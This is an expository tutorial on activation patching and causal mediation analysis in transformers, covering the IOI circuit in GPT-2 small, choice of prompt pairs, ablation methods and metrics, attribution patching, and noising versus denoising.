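# Activation patching and transplantation: testing whether an internal pathway mediates a behaviour, with matched null controls

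## What it means for part of a network to mediate a behaviour

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, then runs it on a second input and replaces the corresponding numbers with the saved ones. If the second output moves towards the first, the replaced part carried at least some of what made the two outputs differ. Statisticians call a variable through which a cause produces its effect a mediator. Claims that part of a network "mediates" a behaviour, often with a percentage attached, use the word in this sense, so the statistical definitions of mediation and many of their difficulties apply to them too.

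### How a transformer computes its output

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token. An activation is any vector that the network computes at one place during a forward pass.

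The vector at each token position then travels up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of the stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$, and the two added terms come from the two halves of the layer: attention ($a$) and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP ($m$).

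Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then adds up the value vectors from these positions in proportion to their weights and writes the result into the residual stream. A head "attends to" a token when much of its weight falls on that token's position. The MLP processes each position separately, using only the information already there.

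After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so the output of a single attention head is a separate term in a sum, and a researcher can replace that term with another. A component is any unit whose output can be replaced in this way, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this additive picture is an approximation, because it leaves out the normalisation that rescales the stream.

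### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which analysed how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs one simple task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and choosing the name that appears only once solves it.

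Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this shape by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names. The logit difference measures only the model's preference between the two names.

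They traced the skill to 26 heads. The table lists the main groups in the order information passes through them. Each head is labelled with its layer number, a point and its head number, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | the second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
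| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and pass the signal into the queries of the name movers, which turns them away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final "to" | Contribute little in a normal run; as a group, take over when the name movers are out of action |

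The full circuit has more parts than the table shows. Two more heads, called induction heads, do much the same job as the duplicate-token heads by a different mechanism, and two "negative" name movers lower the logit of the correct name. The MLP layers remain largely unexplained. Removing any one of them except the first left performance good, but removing all the MLP layers after the first destroyed it.

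Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Yet in an undisturbed run, the name movers carry the answer to the output. So a component can mediate a behaviour without being necessary for it, and a test that measures only the effect of removing the component will miss its role.

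### Cause, mediator and outcome

The definitions now in use go back to Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first published in 2001. His example is a drug that acts on a disease and also gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug is the cause, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin is the mediator.

The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it, with patients free to take as much aspirin as they like. The direct effect is the change in recovery from giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change in recovery from giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug, while withholding the drug throughout so that any change is due to the aspirin.

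The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The direct effect is zero because it is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the treatment cures the patient, because the patient then takes the drug and aspirin together. This cannot happen in a purely linear system, but it can in a transformer, which is nonlinear.

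In IOI, the cause can be which name the sentence repeats. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The outcome is the logit difference, and the proposed mediator could be the output of the S-inhibition heads at the final token. To measure the indirect effect, one keeps the original sentence but replaces those heads' outputs with their outputs on the changed sentence. To measure the direct effect, one changes the sentence and holds the heads at their original outputs.

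"Direct" here means "by any route that avoids the chosen heads", and a transformer always has such a route. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream carries information past every component as well as through it. The question is therefore usually how much of an effect passes through a component, rather than whether that component is the only channel.

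### Why a network is an unusually good subject

In medicine, researchers usually can't observe the indirect effect, because they can't observe the same patient under two treatments at once. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, learning how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated requires treating that patient, who can then no longer be observed untreated. Pearl therefore spends much of his paper on the assumptions under which one can estimate the indirect effect from groups of different people.

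Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that a network does not have this problem. An experimenter can run the same prompt through the same model any number of times and set any internal variable to any value on each run. In the example, this would mean treating the patient and noting the aspirin taken, then returning the patient to exactly the same state as before and giving the aspirin alone. A network also has no hidden variables. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe networks as completely closed and controlled systems, in which the hard part is finding the regularities worth describing among so many measurable details, rather than estimating an effect.

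This advantage guarantees only that the measured number is the true result of that intervention on that prompt. The intervention may still have changed things the experimenter did not intend to change.

### Information that is present but not used

A common alternative to intervening is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the property is decodable, meaning that the activation contains enough information to recover it. It doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

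Geiger and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*, but their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle unit affects the output. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, yet overwriting that unit with 9, or any other number, leaves the output at 6.

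Mediation requires two links: the cause must change the variable, and that change must alter the outcome. A probe tests only the first link, while ablation, which deletes an activation or sets it to zero, tests only the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that ablation can also disturb unrelated information. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", for example, its activations carry information about the landmark, but also that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location. Replacing an activation with one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same. If the answer then moves from Rome towards Paris, both links hold for the information about the landmark.

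Trained networks, too, do not always use the information that a probe can decode from them, though the gap is less absolute than in the toy example. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model that they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and then deleted chosen features. Deleting features that mattered to the probe, but did not rank high for their influence on the answer, flipped 6% of answers. Deleting features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13% to 27%, depending on how many were deleted, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Mattering to the probe was thus a weak guide to use, though these features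 flipped six times as many answers as random ones. Over five resamplings the gap between the two groups was smaller, with 10.5% of answers flipped for features that ranked high on both counts and 5.9% for those that mattered mainly to the probe.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a sharper separation, in a simpler setting, between what a probe can decode and what a model relies on. The researchers trained two-layer models, with one head per layer, to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream with a correlation of about 0.67, yet deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Preventing the second layer's head from attending to the bracket due to be closed cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by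 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen attention link cut it by 1.4. When the researchers intervened on the head's queries and keys, they found that the probed directions do play some part in steering its attention. The deletion experiment therefore shows only that the model can do without these directions at the place where they were deleted, in very small models and on a task that comes down to retrieving one token.

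### How the idea entered the study of networks

In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the first hints of the present causal approach to 2017 and 2018, when a few groups began to alter activations instead of only reading them. They suggest that this change came partly from dissatisfaction with probing, whose claims were often not tested causally.

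In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied the full framework of mediation analysis to gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", the model they used for illustration gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1, and this more than ninetyfold increase was the total effect. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set chosen neurons to the values they took under "man". They did the same for attention heads on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, where changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Matching the full set was easier than it sounds, because many of the other heads reduced the effect.

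A year later, Geiger and colleagues started from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. For example, a network might add three numbers by first computing the sum of the first two at some location. To test this, we can run the network on 4, 5 and 6, save the activation at that location, and write it in while the network runs on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They called this an interchange intervention. In their toy network with the idle unit, the same swap on that unit leaves the output at 6, which shows that the probe's result was misleading.

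Meng and colleagues applied the idea to factual recall in 2022, calling it causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, so that the model tended to lose the answer ("Seattle"). They then restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that few people still used noise, partly because slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to answer, and they recommended using a second real prompt for the contrast instead. Researchers still use the names "causal tracing", "interchange intervention", "resample ablation"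 and "causal mediation analysis" for broadly the same operation.

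## Choosing the prompts, the outcome measure and the site

Before running a patch, a researcher must choose two prompts to compare, a way to score the output, and the activations to replace. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied these choices in models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found that reasonable tests of the same behaviour in the same model can identify different components.

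### What the prompt pair varies

Most patching experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is nearly identical but changed so that the model does not show it. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and copies an activation from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). Zhang and Nanda always used the clean run as the donor, so a successful patch moved the corrupted run's output towards the clean answer.

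A patch can carry over only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this by pairing "The Colosseum is in" with different prompts. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, so patching locates the activations that carry the landmark. The Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark but changes the language, so patching locates where the model stores the language of the text. If one prompt ends in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", patching locates the part of the model that selects which fact about the Colosseum to recall.

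Patching a component that does the same thing in both runs has no effect, however much the behaviour depends on it. For example, a pair of prompts that differ only in naming Angela Merkel or Joe Biden will not reveal a component that represents "this is a political leader". An effect of zero therefore means only that the component does not carry the difference between the two prompts.

In the IOI task, similar small edits to a prompt test different things. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the first name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer and moves it from the first name to the second. Swapping the two names throughout changes the answer but keeps it in first place. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repetition, so the sentence no longer has a right answer of the same kind.

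Zhang and Nanda measured the consequences in GPT-2 small by patching one attention head at a time, averaging over 500 prompts, and counting a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected five helpful heads: three of the four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, and one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random names and left the later "John" unchanged, they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. Both lists are accurate but incomplete, and a researcher who ran only the first test could wrongly dismiss two of the name movers, the heads that write the answer.

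The remedy is to use several prompt pairs, each varying one thing. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses one set of corrupted prompts that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content.

### Four ways to remove information

Replacing key words with similar ones, as in all these examples, is called symmetric token replacement. Gaussian noise also alters the input, by adding random numbers to the vectors that represent the key words. Mean ablation and zero ablation need no second prompt, because they overwrite an activation directly.

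| Method | What it leaves in place | Risk of an unusual state |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric token replacement | Everything the two prompts share | Low for each run by itself; higher for the mixture that a patch creates |
| Gaussian noise | The other words, and whatever survives of the key words | High: the model never met such inputs in training |
| Mean ablation | Whatever is constant across the prompts in the average | Moderate: the average may match no real prompt |
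| Zero ablation | Nothing that the activation carried | High: zero has no special meaning for most activations |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. Replacing an activation with its average over IOI sentences with random names removes the particular names but keeps the information that the next word should be a name. Using an average over ordinary web text would remove that too.

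Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information. On clean IOI sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After token replacement they kept this pattern, with the two names exchanged. After noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Someone who used only noise might therefore conclude that these heads carry half the effect.

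The choice between noise and replacement also affected a well-known claim by Meng and colleagues, who had used noise to trace factual recall to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Yet for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, so no fixed correction can convert results from one method into the other.

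Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists. Later work has largely followed this recommendation. For example, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses activations from a second prompt in its evaluations.

Natural prompts do not guarantee natural internal states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple geometric argument. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. This point is outside the disc, although both of its sources were natural. The same can happen whenever a patch replaces only part of a vector.

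Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in three common kinds of intervention. A shift is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the output can then move in the expected direction for the wrong reason. Their examples of misleading shifts are synthetic, so they show that the problem is possible but not how often it affects real studies.

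A researcher can check whether patching produces unusual activations by comparing patched activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did so for Gemma 3, an open model. The ratio of each altered activation's length to its original length stayed between 0.91 and 1.10, while the ratio for ordinary pairs of activations was mostly between 0.90 and 1.11. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the natural average exceeds 2. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between dimensions. A typical draw from a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean by this measure, so with hundreds of dimensions a cut-off of 2 would flag almost everything unless the distance is first rescaled.

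### Matching the tokens

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. If one name takes a single token and its replacement takes two, every later word shifts by one position. Copying the activation at "position 12" then overwrites one word's activation with a different word's. The activation may also encode its token's position, so the patch could change positional information as well as content.

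This requirement restricts which tasks a researcher can study. Zhang and Nanda matched the length of each factual pair, used single-token names, and kept the numbers in their addition problems no higher than 250 because larger ones often split into several tokens. A pair that works for one model may fail for another, since models divide text differently. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, could not complete a comparison on Gemma-2-2B that required a two-digit number to be one token, because Gemma splits "42" into two.

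### The outcome measure

The researcher next needs a number that summarises the output. Here $P_{\text{clean}}(t)$ is the probability that the clean run assigns to token $t$, and $P(t)$ is the probability that the run under test assigns to it.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide | What it can exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of the right answer minus logit of a chosen wrong one | Changes that affect both answers equally | Damage that lowers only the wrong answer |
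| Probability | $P(\text{right answer})$ | Changes when the answer is very unlikely or nearly certain | Changes in between |
| Log probability | $\ln P(\text{right answer})$ | Gains once the answer is nearly certain | Changes that favour a whole class of answers, such as all names |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$ | Which answer gained or lost | Changes unrelated to the task |
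| Generated text | A score for what the model writes | Effects too small to change a word | Small effects that change an early word, and with it all that follows |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is roughly linear in that sum. A component that raises the logit difference by 2 therefore has almost the same effect on it whatever the other components contribute. The resulting change in probability, however, depends heavily on the starting logit difference. If the right answer's logit is 1 below that of the only alternative, adding 2 raises its probability from 27% to 73%. If it is 6 below, the same addition raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%.

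Probability also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted IOI runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Patching the negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold, but its effect on the logit difference was easily detected. The choice of measure also changed where factual recall appeared to happen. With token replacement, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

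Dividing by a very small number creates a different distortion. Zhang and Nanda tried a measure, taken from earlier work on arithmetic, that divides the gain in probability by the corrupted run's probability of the right answer. That probability was often tiny, so the measure exaggerated small differences between layers into a sharp peak. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, used a plain difference for a similar reason. The normalised difference was too sensitive wherever the model already suppressed the right token.

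In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the IOI task to explain a serious weakness of the logit difference. If the corrupted prompt reverses the right answer, the logit difference might be −3 in the corrupted run and +3 in the clean one. A patch that breaks the model so that it favours neither name brings the difference to 0. That counts as 50% recovery, even though the patch carried no information about the right answer. Recording the two logits separately helps to expose this, because a useful patch should raise the logit of the right answer as well as lower that of the wrong one.

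A fixed preference for one answer can also distort the result. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 small has a bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary" whatever the sentence, which is a third of the total logit difference. Using each prompt once as clean and once as corrupted cancels this bias.

KL divergence suits behaviours with no single right answer, but a patch can change the output a lot without moving it towards the donor. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) divides the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs by the divergence between the outputs for the two unpatched contexts. A patch that breaks the model can score highly on this ratio. The study therefore benefits from also measuring the share of the ten most likely tokens that match the donor's context.

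Some behaviours appear only in longer text. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measured how patching changed the fraction of output lines that looked like code, judging by indentation, brackets and keywords. It counted a model as passing if patching the five layers that the system prompt affected most changed this fraction by over 0.01 more than patching the five least affected. With ten queries per model, such a small margin is weak evidence, because one differently formatted answer could change the result by more than that.

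Using several measures takes little extra computation, because one run can supply them all. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that KL divergence and a measure based on an internal vector highlighted nearly the same components of Llama-3.1-8B on one task. Where measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) still uses it for models that process both images and text, following Zhang and Nanda's advice.

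### The site

A patch replaces activations at a site, which is a layer, component or direction at a given token position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large sites and moving to smaller ones. The largest common choice is the whole residual stream at one layer and position.

In Nanda's IOI example, the prompts differ only in the name that opens the main clause, "John" in one and "Mary" in the other. In early layers, restoring the residual stream at that name brings back the clean answer. In late layers, the patch works only at the final token. The change happens around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. These patches locate the information at each stage, but finding what moved it requires patching individual heads.

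Information moves only forwards through the text, so the activations before the first difference between the prompts are identical in both runs. Patching at those positions always has zero effect, and a researcher should not count these zeros as evidence that an effect is confined to a few places.

Meng and colleagues restored windows of neighbouring MLP layers, and Zhang and Nanda later compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. Under noise, with probability as the measure, the peak effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects. The layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone, or the window may block corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between them. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole and does not show that its central layer matters.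 Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first.

### Attribution patching, a faster approximation

Patching each site separately takes one forward pass per site, which soon becomes impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron sites on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let $a$ be the recipient's activation at a site, $a'$ the donor's, and $M$ the outcome as a function of that activation. Then

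$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$ gives the rate at which the outcome changes with each number in $a$. The method multiplies this rate by the distance the patch would move the activation, assuming that the rest of the network responds linearly. It needs one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every site. Nanda estimated that the method reduces computation 30,000-fold for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

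The approximation works best for small changes. Nanda found it good for attention heads in GPT-2 small, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which it misses important sites:

- Saturation: when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the query or key barely moves it, so the gradient is almost zero. The full patch may still move the weight a long way.
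- Cancellation: a site may help the answer by one route and hurt it by another. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look negligible.

Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for patched queries and keys. To limit cancellation, it also repeats the estimate with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to select candidate sites, then actually patching those sites. This removes false positives but cannot recover sites that the estimates failed to select. They therefore patch random subsets of the remaining sites to put a statistical upper limit on what the search may have missed.

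Zhang and Wang measured the error of ordinary attribution patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2 small's IOI task, head 4.11 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Zhang and Wang's correction, which adds a term for the curvature of the network's response, moved this head up to 12th. The correction often helps, but on factual recall in Gemma-2-9B it reduced the error only from 61% to 57%, and on IOI in Pythia-410M its one-step version doubled the error. RelP, a newer alternative, changes how the method assigns credit, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found it effective on the MIB benchmark. A claim that depends on the size of an effect still requires an actual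 patch.

### What to write down before the run

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method. Their checklist covers the size of the components, whether a patch changes a whole output or a single connection, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether it targets the proposed circuit or everything outside it. Fixing these choices in advance prevents a researcher from trying many combinations and reporting only the most favourable result.

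For a test of the S-inhibition heads, the record might contain:

- The prompts: IOI sentences with one-token names and equal lengths, in which the corrupted version changes the second "John" to "Mary". Each prompt serves once as clean and once as corrupted. The record also gives the rule for dropping sentences that the model gets wrong, since the result will apply only to those that remain.
- The patch: the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at the final token, all replaced together, with the clean run as donor.
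- The reason for choosing this site: an earlier study, a probe that could read the relevant information there, or a search over many sites, which calls for a statistical correction.
- The outcome: the logit difference, with both logits and the KL divergence saved alongside it.
- The decision rule: the number of prompts, the control patch, and the size of effect that would count for or against the hypothesis.

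## Patching a component in both directions

A patch can run in either direction between the two prompts. Denoising writes a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns, while noising writes a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much disappears. Zhang and Nanda always used denoising, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the default in current work. The same component can score very differently in the two directions, so two studies may disagree about which components matter only because they patched in different directions.

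### Four forward passes

Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, and $M$ a component. $M(a)$ is the component's output on the clean prompt, and $Y$ is the outcome, for example the logit difference in favour of the clean prompt's answer. A complete test takes four forward passes:

1. Run the clean prompt, save $M(a)$ and record $Y(a)$.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, save $M(a')$ and record $Y(a')$.
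3. Run the corrupted prompt again with $M(a)$ written in, and record $Y(a', M(a))$.
4. Run the clean prompt again with $M(a')$ written in, and record $Y(a, M(a'))$.

In the third and fourth passes, everything after the patched site recomputes as usual. The four outcomes give four quantities:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(a) - Y(a')$$
$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$
$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$
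$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

INT, the interaction, is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much more the component matters when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt than when it is processing the corrupted one. All components share the first two passes and each needs two more, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 290 passes per pair of prompts.

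Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Pearl's natural indirect effect, measured with the treatment withheld, is the denoising effect if the clean prompt is the treatment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the noising effect and call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" (PIE). *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a statistics paper, calls the denoising effect the "pure" natural indirect effect and the noising effect the "total" natural indirect effect. Readers can tell which effect the term refers to in a patching study by checking which two runs the researchers subtracted.

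### Two small networks

Suppose a network's output depends on one component $M$ and on the rest of the network, $B$. Both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The table shows what happens when the output is the larger of the two, their product, or their average.

| Output | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a')$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
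| $\max(M, B)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | −1 |
| $M \times B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | +1 |
| $(M + B)/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the first network, either part can produce the output alone. Restoring $M$ brings back the whole effect, but corrupting $M$ changes nothing because $B$ still produces the output. In the second network, the output needs both parts, so restoring $M$ alone brings back none of the effect and corrupting it removes all of it. A researcher who patched in only one direction would conclude that $M$ carries all of the effect in one network and none of it in the other, and patching in the opposite direction would reverse both conclusions.

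Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND circuits. Components that can each do the same job form an OR, and components that depend on one another in series, such as a later head that reads what an earlier head wrote, form an AND. The case of Pearl's patient, who needs both the drug and the aspirin, is an example of an AND. Aspirin alone does nothing for him, but withholding it during treatment prevents his recovery.

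Heimersheim and Nanda also give an example closer to a transformer. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer, which responds when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the vector for either word disrupts the completion. In denoising, only restoring the neuron recovers it. This works even though the head remains corrupted, because the neuron's saved value already includes the effect of a clean head. Successfully denoising a late component therefore doesn't show that earlier ones are irrelevant.

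Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used patching in both directions to classify the connections between components. They searched GPT-2 small for important connections, once by noising and once by denoising, and kept the two lists about equally long. They labelled connections that only noising found as AND, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that both found as ADDER, meaning that their effects add up. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did clearly more. Removing a single OR connection did little, but this is weak support, since the OR label was given only to connections that noising had missed.

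In the IOI task, OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, and AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. ADDER connections contributed significantly more to the output than either type. The labels depend on the cut-off for each list, because an additive connection that just misses one list is labelled AND or OR. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how well localisation holds up in post-training, uses the same combination of noising and denoising.

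The direction of patching also affects automatic searches that remove one connection at a time. If two connections form an OR, a search that uses noising removes whichever it tests first, because removing that one changes nothing, and then keeps the other, which has become essential. Which connection it keeps therefore depends on the order of the search. When Chen and colleagues repeated searches with 30 random seeds, noising alone produced more variable circuits than noising and denoising combined.

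### Sufficiency and necessity

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Neither property implies the other, since $M$ is sufficient but not necessary in the max network, and necessary but not sufficient in the product network.

Whether a component counts as sufficient or necessary depends on the experiment. A component is sufficient only given everything that the corrupted run already supplies. In the Nobel example, the neuron restores the answer only because the later parts of the model still work. Necessity is tested with the rest of the network intact and free to respond. In the max network, neither part is necessary alone, yet corrupting both removes the whole effect, so a noising effect of zero does not show that a component plays no role.

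Several recent studies report both properties. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measures them for subject–verb agreement, as changes in the model's preference for the correct verb form. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) puts both on a scale from 0 (like the corrupted run) to 1 (like the clean run). A lower necessity score means that a component is more necessary, because corrupting it destroyed more of the behaviour. A necessity score of 0.2 corresponds to a noising effect of 80% of the total.

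*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines the step from "patching this set of components changes the behaviour" to "this set is *the* mechanism". The second claim also implies that the behaviour would fail without the set and that no other set could produce it, neither of which the experiment established. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing the first. Even if a set passes both tests, other sets might also produce the behaviour.

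They also argue that necessity concerns what would have happened on a particular input, so an average over prompts cannot establish it. This is less of a problem in studying networks than in studying patients, because a researcher can repeat a network's run exactly. But the answer still depends on the replacement value and on which other parts the researcher holds fixed, and a bare claim of necessity does not specify either.

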